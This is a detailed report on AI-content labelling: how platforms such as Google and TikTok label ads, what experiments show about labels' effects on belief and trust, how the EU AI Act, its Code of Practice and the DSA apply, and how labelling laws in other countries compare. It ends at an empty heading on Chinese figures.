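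Google relies on advertisers to report their own AI use, as Android Central's *You can now spot AI-generated Google ads* notes. PPC Land's *Google shifts AI ad labeling liability entirely to advertisers* lists three exceptions from Google's documentation. Google can apply a label itself if the law requires it, if it receives signals of AI use from another platform, or if one of its fully automated tools made the ad. Advertisers can't remove these labels.

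An advertiser who chooses to label a picture in one of Google's advertising products must label it again when uploading it to another, because each product keeps its own record. Advertisers can instead design their own notice, but Google's software sometimes crops pictures and can cut the notice off. Google's *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* (2026) warns that using its label setting doesn't guarantee compliance with any law.

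When a campaign targets the EU, India or New York, Google can put the AI label on the ad itself. Elsewhere, the label appears only in the ad's menu, so a viewer in Texas has to open the menu to see it. Technical difficulty can't explain this difference. Google may think that most people don't care how an ad was made, or it may want to protect clicks, but its announcements don't show which.

Under a separate Google rule, shops that list goods through Merchant Center have had to keep a metadata tag in AI-generated product images since February 2024, as Rijo (2026) notes in *AI disclosure label*. Software can read the tag, but shoppers don't see it on the picture.

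### TikTok puts the notice on the ad

TikTok requires the most of advertisers. Under its policy on *Misleading and false content*, an ad that AI generated or significantly changed must have TikTok's AI label or a clear notice from the advertiser. TikTok's label stays at the bottom of the video for as long as the ad runs. According to TikTok's instructions, advertisers who submit an ad with the label on can't turn it off unless they change the video or image. If they copy the campaign, the setting resets and they have to turn it on again.

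The companies also disagree about what counts as a significant edit. Suppose a furniture shop photographs a real sofa and uses AI to put a beach behind it. Meta gives background generation as an example of a significant edit, so the ad would get a label in the menu. TikTok lists background changes as minor edits, so the ad would need no notice there.

A strict rule helps viewers only if the company enforces it. The Irish Examiner's *Fake AI-generated ads are on the rise* reports that AI-generated ads for fake health products were still rampant on TikTok despite its policies. People who sell fake medicine have no reason to disclose that their ads are AI-generated, because the disclosure would warn their customers. TikTok therefore has to catch these ads itself, and it loses revenue on each one it rejects.

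## Do labels help users judge what to trust?

Shoppers who see an AI label on an advertisement for a fake medicine learn that AI generated the doctor in the video, but not whether the pill works, although many would guess that it doesn't. If people usually guess right, a platform that leaves labels off deprives its users of a useful warning. If they often guess wrong, or believe the advertisement anyway, they lose less without the label. Researchers have tested this by showing people posts with and without labels and asking what they believe.

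### Labels about method and labels about harm

In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues compared process labels, which describe how the content was made, with harm labels, which warn that it may mislead. They ran two experiments in late 2023 with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one post, with or without a label, containing an AI-generated picture that journalists or fact-checkers had already flagged as misleading. After an unrelated distraction task, participants rated how far they believed the post's claim.

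Every label lowered belief. In the October experiment, "AI-Generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. A fall of 0.27 means that the average person who saw the label was more sceptical than about 61% of the people who saw none. In December, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

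In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) found no such advantage for harm labels. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half with AI-generated or AI-altered pictures and half with real news photographs. One group saw "AI-generated" on three of the six AI pictures, another saw "Misleading", and a third saw no labels. Participants then rated whether the event in each picture had really happened. Both labels lowered these ratings by about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100 (0.27 standard deviations for "AI-generated" and 0.28 for "Misleading").

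The smaller text under "Misleading" also mentioned AI, so the experiment did not cleanly compare the two kinds of label. It does suggest that an extra warning adds little once people know AI made a picture. Wittenberg's participants seem to have read the AI label as a warning too. On average, they said every label helped them at least somewhat to tell whether the content was true, although "AI-Generated" gives no information about that.

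A process label also costs a platform less than a fact-check, while having part of the same effect. Software can apply an AI label from a file's metadata, whereas a "Misleading" label requires somebody to check the claim and may lead to a lawsuit like John Stossel's.

### True claims lose belief too

Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading posts, so any fall in belief counted as an improvement. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* also covers true posts. In April 2025, its 1,354 participants in the US and the EU were asked to judge 24 posts. The posts paired true or false claims with real photographs or AI images, with six posts for each of the four combinations.

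Labels helped participants reject false claims beside AI images, raising the rate from 82.1% to 84.9%. But people who saw labels were more likely to reject true claims beside AI images and to accept false claims beside real photographs. One post, for example, used a real photograph to support a false claim about an unknown species in Chernobyl.

Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The researchers' measure of this ability fell from 0.47 to 0.41, which is roughly the difference between being right 59% and 58% of the time for someone who doesn't favour either answer. The drop was barely statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that the labels didn't help overall than that they did harm.

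The balance would differ in a real feed, because the experiment used equal numbers of all four kinds of post. News organisations rarely illustrate true stories with realistic AI images, and the researchers had to write the captions for those posts themselves. Labels would do better than in the experiment if a feed were full of AI fakes, and worse if most false posts used old photographs with new captions.

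Participants relied on the labels without trusting them much. In the group that saw only correct labels, 67% said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, and 49% thought some real photographs had been labelled as AI-generated. Neither error had occurred, though the questions may have suggested them to participants.

Text also loses credibility when it is labelled as AI-generated. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) surveyed 3,861 British adults. Their panel recruits people from randomly chosen addresses, so it represents the public better than the volunteer panels in most of these studies. Everyone read an article about universal basic income laid out like a BBC News page, and half saw a line at the end naming ChatGPT as its source.

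That line lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale, or 4% of the range, although the text was the same. It also slightly reduced readers' interest in the policy, but not their support for it or their general worry about misinformation.

Half the participants read a short explanation of generative AI before the article. The label lowered scores by about 0.08 points in that group and about 0.24 in the other, so unfamiliarity seems to explain much of the penalty. When Wang and colleagues ran the survey in mid-2024, 53% of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure. The penalty may be smaller now if more people are familiar with it.

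### When only some posts have labels

Wittenberg and colleagues warned of an "implied authenticity effect": if a platform labels only some AI images, people may take the unlabelled ones for genuine. The idea comes from research on fact-checking by Pennycook and colleagues (2020), who found that warnings on some false headlines made people more inclined to believe the headlines without warnings. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect occurs even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

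Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the idea on AI images by comparing how the three groups rated pictures without labels. People who had seen labels elsewhere rated the unlabelled pictures 0.057 standard deviations higher, which is about 2 points out of 100, or a fifth of the drop in ratings for labelled pictures. Ratings rose 2.4 points for real photographs and 1.1 points for unlabelled AI images, though the rise for AI images was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the effect may therefore have been people trusting real news photographs a little more, which is a benefit.

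These figures allow a rough estimate of whether partial labelling does more good than harm. Rijsbosch and colleagues found platform labels on about a third of the deepfakes from their risky searches. At that rate, if belief falls by 9.1 points for labelled fakes and rises by 1.9 points for unlabelled ones, average belief in the fakes falls by about 1.7 points. Labelling would increase average belief only if the platform labelled fewer than about one fake in six.

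The estimate relies on labels working in a busy feed as they did in a survey where people were asked to judge every picture. The sample was also young, with only 2% of participants aged 55 or over, and the small gain in credibility for unlabelled pictures might change if a platform labelled more or fewer pictures. The average also hides that the fakes gaining credibility are disproportionately those whose makers removed the signals and lied on the declaration.

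Labelling every AI image would solve that problem, but the labels would still show only how an image was made, not whether the claim it accompanies is true. Suppose a newspaper illustrates an accurate report on flooding with an AI image, while a hoaxer posts a real photograph of a flood from ten years ago and claims it shows the city today. A perfect labelling system would label only the newspaper's image. If people read the label as a sign of falsehood, they will doubt the newspaper and trust the hoaxer.

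This also explains why extra trust in real photographs looks harmless in one study and harmful in the other. Pawelczyk and colleagues paired real photographs with events that had happened, whereas *That's another doom I haven't thought about* paired half of its real photographs with false claims.

With fact-checks, Pennycook and colleagues found that also labelling true headlines "Verified" remedied the problem. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" label in the same way. YouTube already has a notice for video that a camera's credentials show to be authentic. On a flood video, the notice would show viewers that the footage was real, but not when or where it was filmed.

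### Arguments and confessions that work anyway

A photograph is evidence of an event because a camera was there, so people have good reason to care whether AI made it. But readers can weigh an argument's reasons without knowing who wrote it.

For *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message from GPT-4o in July 2024. Each message argued for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message.

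The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, whatever the label. Participants who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label, and the study could rule out a difference of more than about 2 points in either direction. Participants did notice the labels, since 92% of those who saw one believed it. The labels didn't change how accurate participants thought the message was, whereas the label in the British survey did. The British label named ChatGPT and appeared on what looked like news, which readers have to take on trust, while Gallegos and colleagues called the AI an expert and had it cite evidence.

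A video confession is worthless as evidence if the person never made it. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made one deepfake of a fictional local official admitting to a bribe and another of a fictional vegan influencer admitting that she had eaten meat. They also filmed real versions with actors. Before the video, some participants read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read that this particular video was a deepfake.

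The table shows how many participants judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason:

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Influencer, real | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

The specific warning had a large effect, but about half of the people who received it still relied on the fake confession. Among people who watched a version of the official's video with noise covering the confession, only 10.4% judged him guilty because of it. Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain the continued reliance on the video, because in each experiment about half of the participants who had read a warning and agreed that the video was fake still used it to find the person guilty.

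The groups were small, at 34 to 60 people each. Participants were also judging a fictional official in a fictional deepfake, and Clark and Lewandowsky accept that some may have lost track of what counted as evidence within the story. A viewer might reasonably assume that a character who confesses on screen is meant to be guilty.

Still, other studies have found the same pattern. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes two further experiments in which a specific warning only partly reduced the effect of a fake accusation. In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) reports a study in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the videos were fake.

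If this holds outside the laboratory, labelling a deepfake that defames a real person is a poor substitute for removing it, and Clark and Lewandowsky recommend considering removal. A false warning on the official's real confession cut the share of people who held it against him from 89.7% to 65.8%, so a politician filmed taking a bribe would benefit if a detector wrongly flagged the video. The general warning also made people less willing to rely on the real confession, so Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings.

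### Admitting AI use and being caught

Labels also affect what people think of whoever posted the content. In 13 experiments reported in *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), participants trusted people and organisations, including professors, managers, artists and investment funds, less if they disclosed using AI. This happened whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Gentler wording didn't remove the penalty, even when people said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the result, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

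Trust fell further when somebody else revealed the AI use, for example after running a detector, than when the creator admitted it. That gives creators a reason to be honest, but only if they are likely to be caught. Suppose a creator loses 10 points of trust by admitting AI use and 15 by being exposed. (Both numbers are invented, since the experiments suggest only which loss is larger.) Staying silent is then the better choice unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. If a platform exposes a third of the creators who stay silent, silent creators lose 5 points on average, half as many as if they had admitted it.

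Schilke and Reimann make a similar point about employers in The Conversation's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025). They say the threat of exposure can motivate people to follow a disclosure rule if the employer enforces it strictly with tools such as AI detectors. Where enforcement is weak, audiences will often trust people who hide their AI use more than people who admit it.

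If a label looks the same whether the creator or the platform added it, viewers can't give creators credit for being open about using AI. A platform could help by showing who supplied the information, as Spotify does for its AI Persona badge.

Trusting a creator is also different from trusting what the creator shows. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a test in which 15 viewers looked at pictures of a war alongside the creators' accounts of how and why they had used AI. Viewers used these accounts to judge the creators, but approving of a disclosure didn't consistently make them believe the picture. That seems right, because an honest account of how somebody made an image of an explosion isn't evidence that the explosion happened.

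More detailed disclosure can also lower trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust*, an experiment with 40 news readers, compared articles with no disclosure, one line about AI use, and a detailed statement. Only the detailed statement lowered trust, but both disclosures made readers check the article's sources more often. Checking sources is a better response than believing or disbelieving a story because of its label, so the single line worked best here, although 40 people is a very small sample. On Kickstarter, by contrast, specific disclosures reduced the penalty for disclosing AI use, perhaps because backers wanted to know who would do the work they were paying for.

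### Wanting to know anyway

All of these experiments measure how labels affect belief or trust. But people may want to know that AI made something even if nothing about it is false. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* also reports on focus groups with 18 people from the US and the EU. Some wanted labels to set the "genuine work" of human artists apart, or to correct unrealistic expectations of what real life looks like. A few weren't interested in AI content and said they wouldn't engage with a post if they knew it was AI-generated.

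Process labels do well by this standard. Participants in Wittenberg's study rated "AI-Generated" 0.65 standard deviations higher than "Misleading" for helping them understand how the content was made. Gallegos and colleagues say that labels may also help people decide what to read or watch, but their experiment didn't test this.

People also can't easily work out who or what made a work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of AI art, found that people tend to credit the works they like to human artists, whether or not a human made them. Someone who wants to support human illustrators is therefore most likely to be wrong about the pictures they enjoy. A missing label is a disadvantage to that person even if the picture makes no claim about the world, and partial labelling makes the mistake easier if they take unlabelled pictures for human work.

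The large social networks require creators to declare AI-generated content only if it is realistic. This makes sense for preventing deception, but it serves users looking for human-made work badly. The creator of an AI-generated watercolour of a fox doesn't have to declare it, though a person looking for human painters would want to know.

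## What does EU law require, and is it enforced?

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, draws much the same line as the social networks do. It requires some people to put a visible label on a fake video of a mayor, but nobody has to put one on an AI-generated watercolour of a fox. These rules are in Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), their purpose is to reduce deception, impersonation, misinformation and fraud, with no mention of helping people find human-made work.

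### Providers mark, deployers disclose

Article 50 gives different duties to those who supply AI systems and those who use them. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name, free or for payment. Under Article 50(2), the provider must mark the system's output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as AI-generated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible, taking cost into account. The duty covers images, audio, video and text, whether realistic or not, so the fox needs an invisible mark even though it needs no label. Systems that only help with standard editing are exempt.

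A deployer uses an AI system professionally and decides how to use it. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, as well as AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose the text if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Any disclosure must be clear and must reach people no later than when they first see or hear the content.

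An advertising agency that makes a fake video of a celebrity is the deployer. Its animators are not separate deployers, and neither is a client that left the decision about AI to the agency.

Article 50(1) also requires providers to design chatbots and other conversational systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The Commission's examples include AI bots on social networks, so an invented influencer whose replies come from AI would have to disclose this when it answers a comment.

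### The platform in between

Under the AI Act, a platform that only hosts other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer. The Commission "strongly encourages" such platforms to preserve marks and labels and to help people detect AI content, but the Act does not require them to.

The uploader often has no duty either. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities, and the Commission's examples include individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, understood the draft guidelines to mean that an individual might still have to disclose a public deepfake on a matter of public interest, but the example in the final version doesn't include that qualification. An unpaid enthusiast with a million followers therefore probably doesn't have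 to label a deepfake, while a sponsored influencer does, because people who regularly earn money from an activity count as professionals.

Suppose a private person asks Google's Gemini for a video of a flooded city centre and posts it on Instagram. Google has to mark the file. The person doesn't have to disclose anything, and Instagram doesn't have to look for the mark or tell anyone what it found. The table applies the same reasoning to other posts, assuming that the uploader made the content after 2 August 2026:

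| Post | Who must mark the file | Who must show viewers a label under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Private person's fake flood video | Generator's provider | Nobody |
| The same video from an influencer with regular income | Generator's provider | The influencer |
| Private person's fake video, made with the platform's own generator | The platform | Nobody |
| Shop's advertisement in which AI makes a product look better than it is | Generator's provider | The shop, or its agency |
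| AI-written news report that an editor has checked and takes responsibility for | Generator's provider | Nobody |

In the third row, the platform is a provider because it offers the generator, so it must mark the file but doesn't have to put a visible label on the post. A company that modifies somebody else's generator and offers it under its own name also becomes a provider.

In the September 2026 test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, ten uploads with valid C2PA credentials got no label. Article 50 required companies that make AI generators to supply signals like these, but it didn't require TikTok, X or YouTube to act on them.

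A platform does not become a deployer under the Act by applying or displaying a label, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). A cautious company can therefore label users' posts without taking on the users' duties, which removes one possible excuse for not labelling.

Some AI-generated files will have no mark, because the marking duty applies to complete open-source AI systems but not to a model released as a component for others to build on. A person who downloads such a model and runs it at home may produce unmarked videos without anyone breaking Article 50.

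### What counts as a deepfake

The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or manipulated image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. According to Reed Smith, the Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so a photorealistic portrait of an invented person can qualify. If somebody created a band like the Velvet Sundown today and earned royalties from it, they would probably have to disclose that its members' photographs were AI-generated.

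Whether something falsely appears authentic depends on how close the resemblance is, what the content tells people, where it appears and what its audience expects. Photorealistic content is more likely to count as a deepfake, but photorealism alone isn't decisive. In a film, AI-generated backgrounds and special effects are unlikely to need a label, but AI-generated actors and real actors made younger with AI need one. Garina, discussing the draft, says the definition covers cloned voices but not talking animals.

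A song with a realistic AI voice is harder to classify. A voice that imitates a famous singer would probably be a deepfake. If the voice belongs to nobody but sounds like it could be a real person's, the broad reading of "existing" might cover it too. Most AI-generated instrumental music, illustrations, novels and game textures don't falsely appear to be something real, so Article 50 doesn't give buyers a right to a visible label.

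For advertisers, the EU test differs from the platforms' own rules. A real product in front of an AI-generated background is not a deepfake, so the furniture shop that puts its sofa on a beach needs no label. TikTok's policy gives the same result, but Meta labels more than the law requires. If AI makes the sofa itself look better than it is, the picture is a deepfake. The shop then has to disclose this when people first see the advertisement, and a notice behind a three-dot menu would probably come too late.

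Artistic, satirical and fictional works can use a less intrusive form of disclosure. The Commission interprets this exception strictly, and it does not cover purely informative or commercial content. Reed Smith points out that every advertising example in the guidelines needs the standard label.

Deepfakes generated before 2 August 2026 need no label, even if they are still circulating. Text is exempt if it was published before that date. When Rijsbosch and colleagues collected their 75 deepfakes at the end of August, many of the videos were probably old enough to be exempt.

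### Marks that should survive an upload

Article 50(2) does not specify which technique providers should use. In the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues set out a voluntary way to comply. They concluded that no single technique currently meets all four of the Act's requirements for content that can spread online, so providers that sign the code agree to use both digitally signed metadata that records the use of AI and an invisible watermark in the content itself.

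The watermark is a backup for when the metadata is lost, as in a screenshot. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so signatories only have to watermark it, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). The code acknowledges that watermarks are less reliable in short texts.

Signatories must also offer a tool that detects their marks. It must be free, although providers with fewer than a million monthly users can sometimes charge, according to PPC Land (2026). By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detection methods work together, for example through a shared system or a readable pointer in the file. That could fix some of the mismatches between companies' software. It would remove a technical excuse for not labelling content, but platforms would still have to decide to use the tools.

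Under the code, providers must make marks that withstand screenshots and must forbid users to remove them, but platforms are only encouraged to preserve metadata on uploaded files. The law firm Slaughter and May criticises the code for offering limited reassurance about what happens when someone removes the marks anyway. The code also makes it optional for providers to offer users a visible mark.

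The code's second section is for deployers and comes with a free EU icon in three variants, including "AI GENERATED" for fully synthetic content and "AI MODIFIED" for content that AI only altered. Meta failed to make this distinction when it put "Made with AI" on retouched photographs. Deployers can use their own label if it follows the same rules on design and placement. On a video, the label must appear at the start and again after interruptions such as advertising breaks, and nothing on the screen may cover it.

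A creator on Instagram or TikTok cannot fully control whether viewers see a label. The platform decides where its buttons and captions go, and whether its own AI label appears on the video or in a menu. Garina says that deployers may rely on the labelling tools of very large online platforms to meet their obligations. But the creator is still legally responsible if the tool puts the notice where few people look. The Commission suggests that deployers use contracts with their distribution partners to keep labels visible. A television company could do this, but an ordinary influencer could not.

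### Who signed, and with what complaints

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate in July 2026. Signing doesn't prove that a company complies with the law, but regulators will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and may treat it as a mitigating factor when they set fines. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that their methods work.

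By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission (2026). Section 1, on marking, had 103 signatories and Section 2, on visible labels, had 219, so 56 had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed only Section 1. The signatories of Section 2 include Lufthansa, Getty Images, several Greek newspapers and the south-eastern European offices of the advertising group McCann.

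Google and Meta have a legal reason for signing only Section 1, because they are providers of AI generators but not deployers of what their users post. Their signatures therefore commit them to invisible marks and detection tools, but not to showing labels on Instagram or YouTube.

TikTok, X, xAI, Amazon, Apple and Spotify are not on the list, though none seems to have publicly refused to sign. Companies with their own generators must mark their output whether they sign or not, and a missing signature doesn't show that a company fails to do so. Adobe and Luma are also absent. Adobe's files carried valid credentials in the September test, while Luma's had no machine-readable signal.

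Google and Meta complained about the rules while signing. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, warned that more regulatory complexity could conflict with Europe's aims of competitiveness and simplification, and that too many overlapping labels and legal notices would make it harder for people to get clear information. Four days later, Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, made nearly the same two points for Meta.

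Clutter is a reasonable concern in general, since people already overlook many labels. But it is an odd objection to the section these companies signed, because users cannot see watermarks. Section 2 covers visible labels, and its common icon should reduce the number of competing designs. A platform can also avoid duplicate labels by showing one notice when it receives both a creator declaration and a provenance signal. The complaint about complexity concerns the companies' own costs, which are real but separate from whether users get confused.

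Meta had refused to sign a different EU code in 2025, on general-purpose AI models, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act. PPC Land notes that a company can reject one code and accept the other without contradiction.

The rules became stricter in one respect and looser in another before they were final. The code's drafters dropped an option for providers to use a provenance certificate instead of watermarking text, while the Commission added translations, source code and short outputs to the list of content that needs no marking. The question-and-answer page for the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* says that more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and elsewhere contributed to the code. The changes alone don't show whose arguments succeeded.

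Garina argues that too much still depends on case-by-case judgement, including where ordinary editing ends and a deepfake begins. This uncertainty affects creators more than large platforms, which can afford lawyers and mostly have no duty to label.

### Four more months for existing generators

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to mark their output (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Systems launched later had to comply at once, and deployers got no extra time to label deepfakes. Luma's unmarked files in September were therefore probably lawful if its generator was on the EU market before 2 August.

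Kling's files raise a different problem, because they carry a mark that the tested platforms mostly seemed not to read. A national authority would have to decide whether such a mark is "interoperable", as the Act requires.

A new ban also took effect on the day the extra time ran out. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that it covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A label does not exempt a system from the ban.

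Instagram announced its rule against recommending unlabelled realistic AI posts on the same day, but neither the marking deadline nor the ban required such a rule.

### What the Digital Services Act adds

The Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closer to requiring platforms themselves to label. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population (European Board for Digital Services, 2026). These services must assess the systemic risks they create, such as risks to elections, public health or fundamental rights (Article 34), and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them (Article 35).

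Article 35(1) of the Digital Services Act lists measures that a platform may use. Under point (k), a platform can make deepfakes distinguishable through "prominent markings" on its interface and give users an easy way to indicate such content. The definition closely follows the one in the AI Act, but it applies whoever uploaded the content. A private person's fake flood footage can therefore contribute to a risk that Instagram must address, even though that person has no duty to label it.

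The word "may" leaves the platform a choice. If a platform found that deepfakes of candidates were a serious risk before an election, it could label them, remove them, recommend them less widely, or combine these measures. To prove a breach, the Commission would have to show that the platform's measures as a whole were inadequate, so one unlabelled video would not be enough. Rijsbosch and colleagues found platform labels on only a third of deepfakes from risky searches. That kind of finding would be more useful evidence, though the platform could answer that it had already removed or demoted many others.

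Point (k) also describes the labels as "prominent", so a notice two clicks away would be a weak example of that measure if a platform claimed to be reducing a risk through labels.

These rules don't cover most of the music services and marketplaces in earlier sections. By the beginning of 2026, the Commission had designated Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat and Amazon's shop as very large, but not Spotify, Deezer, Etsy or Steam. Point (k) covers only images, audio and video, so it doesn't apply to AI-written text such as books on Amazon or posts on LinkedIn.

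### Who can impose a fine

| | AI Act, Article 50 | DSA, Articles 34 and 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers and deployers | Very large online platforms and search engines |
| Main enforcer | National market surveillance authorities | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Rough maximum for Meta | $6.8 billion | $13.5 billion |
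| Rough maximum for a creator with €50,000 a year | €1,500 | Not covered |

The figures for Meta assume that its annual revenue is four times its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, which was $56.31 billion. The creator's maximum is so low because the AI Act uses the lower of the two amounts for small and medium-sized businesses, and a self-employed influencer would probably count as one.

The largest possible fines for breaking Article 50 therefore apply to companies that fail to mark their generators' output. Meta could face a large fine under the DSA for failing to show viewers a label, but only if the Commission proved that Meta's measures against a systemic risk were inadequate.

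National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing Article 50, but the AI Office, a department of the Commission, can supervise AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, as Google does with Gemini. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, shares responsibility for enforcing the Act.

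Member states had to name their national authorities by 2 August 2025. Italy gave market surveillance to its National Cybersecurity Agency and Denmark gave the leading role to its Agency for Digital Government, but many countries missed the deadline. So a creator's chance of hearing from a regulator in the first months of the labelling duty may have depended on where they lived.

The guidelines that these authorities will use were also slow to become official. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that they apply only after formal adoption, once all language versions are ready. On 5 November, the page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) listed every official EU language except Romanian. The delay didn't suspend Article 50, and the guidelines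 are not binding, but a regulator might prefer to wait for them before bringing a difficult case.

### No known labelling case

By early December 2026, no authority was publicly known to have opened a case, demanded information or imposed a fine over a missing AI label or mark under Article 50. Some inquiries may have begun, since national regulators don't always announce them.

Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, sees signs that the regulator is already at work. The AI Board met on 17 September to discuss enforcement priorities, cooperation between national authorities and the new transparency duties. The meeting shows preparation, but it doesn't show that anyone has opened a case. Four months is also a short time to investigate a company, and by then the marking duty for existing generators had applied for only a few days.

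In March 2024 the Commission used its DSA powers to send formal requests for information to eight services, including Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube, about how they were reducing the risks of generative AI, such as the viral spread of deepfakes. It does not appear to have made any public finding about AI labels since.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because X sold its blue "verified" checkmark without meaningfully checking who was behind an account, which misled users about people's identities. The Commission has therefore penalised a misleading label, but not a missing AI label. Its July 2026 preliminary finding against Meta concerned features it considered addictive, such as infinite scroll and autoplay.

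A case against someone who posted an unlabelled deepfake would be hard to prove. The authority would have to show that the uploader was acting in a professional capacity, that viewers could mistake the content for something real, and that AI generated it on or after 2 August 2026. The signed, time-stamped metadata described in the Code of Practice could establish the date. But copies downloaded from a platform have usually lost it, so an investigator might have to ask the uploader or the platform for the original file.

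## Which laws elsewhere put the duty on platforms?

Since 1 September 2025, China has required platforms such as Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, to check content for signs of AI and tell users what they find. India has required something similar of large social networks since February 2026, and California's duty starts on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act does not require Instagram to tell viewers that a file is AI-generated, even when the file comes with a signed record that AI generated it. South Korea and New York also have labelling laws, but those mainly bind AI companies and advertisers.

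| | What triggers the duty | What the platform must do | Status in December 2026 | Penalty | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | A mark in the file, the uploader's declaration, or traces the platform detects | Put a notice by the content and record its finding in the file | In force since 1 September 2025 | Left to other laws | Mass removals; warnings and correction orders for three apps |
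| California | Provenance data in a widely adopted format | Read it, show it, let users inspect it, not knowingly strip it | Starts 1 January 2027 | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | None possible yet |
| India | Realistic AI content on a large social network | Ask the uploader, check the answer, label | In force since 20 February 2026 | Possible loss of immunity for users' posts | No running count |
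| South Korea | A company offers a generative AI service | Nothing for content made elsewhere | In force since 22 January 2026 | Up to 30 million won, for AI companies | Fines on hold for at least a year |
| New York | An advertisement contains an AI-generated performer | Nothing; the advertiser must disclose | In force since 9 June 2026 | $1,000, then $5,000 | Google offers a label on the ad itself |

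### China grades the label by the evidence

China's labelling rules, translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), have put duties on platforms since September 2025. A month before they took effect, Wang Hao, who runs a guesthouse in Lanzhou, posted a video of his "new Maybach", and old friends rang to ask for loans. AI had generated the car and nothing on the screen disclosed it, according to *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026), an article from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

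Chinese law requires a platform to first check a video's metadata for the hidden label that AI generators must write there. If the platform finds one, it must put a conspicuous notice by the video describing it as AI-generated. If the hidden label is missing but the uploader declares that the video was made with AI, the notice must describe it as possibly AI-generated. If the uploader declares nothing but the platform detects a visible AI mark or other traces of AI generation, the notice must describe the video as suspected AI content.

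This grading deals quite well with the problem Meta had with the photographers. "Suspected" on a real photograph is still a mistake, but a smaller one than "Made with AI". Oddly, content whose uploader admits using AI is labelled only as something that "might" be AI-generated, presumably because a declaration isn't proof.

In all three cases the platform must also write its own name or code and a reference number into the file. A clip that moves from Douyin to Weibo should therefore carry Douyin's finding. The measures forbid anyone from maliciously deleting, altering or forging labels.

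China's rules also cover more than the EU's. They apply to text, images, audio and video, and the platform's duty applies whether or not the content looks realistic. An AI-generated watercolour of a fox, for example, should already carry a hidden label when it is uploaded, and a platform that detects the label must tell viewers that the image is AI-generated. This helps people looking for human painters more than Article 50 does.

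### What the Chinese figures count

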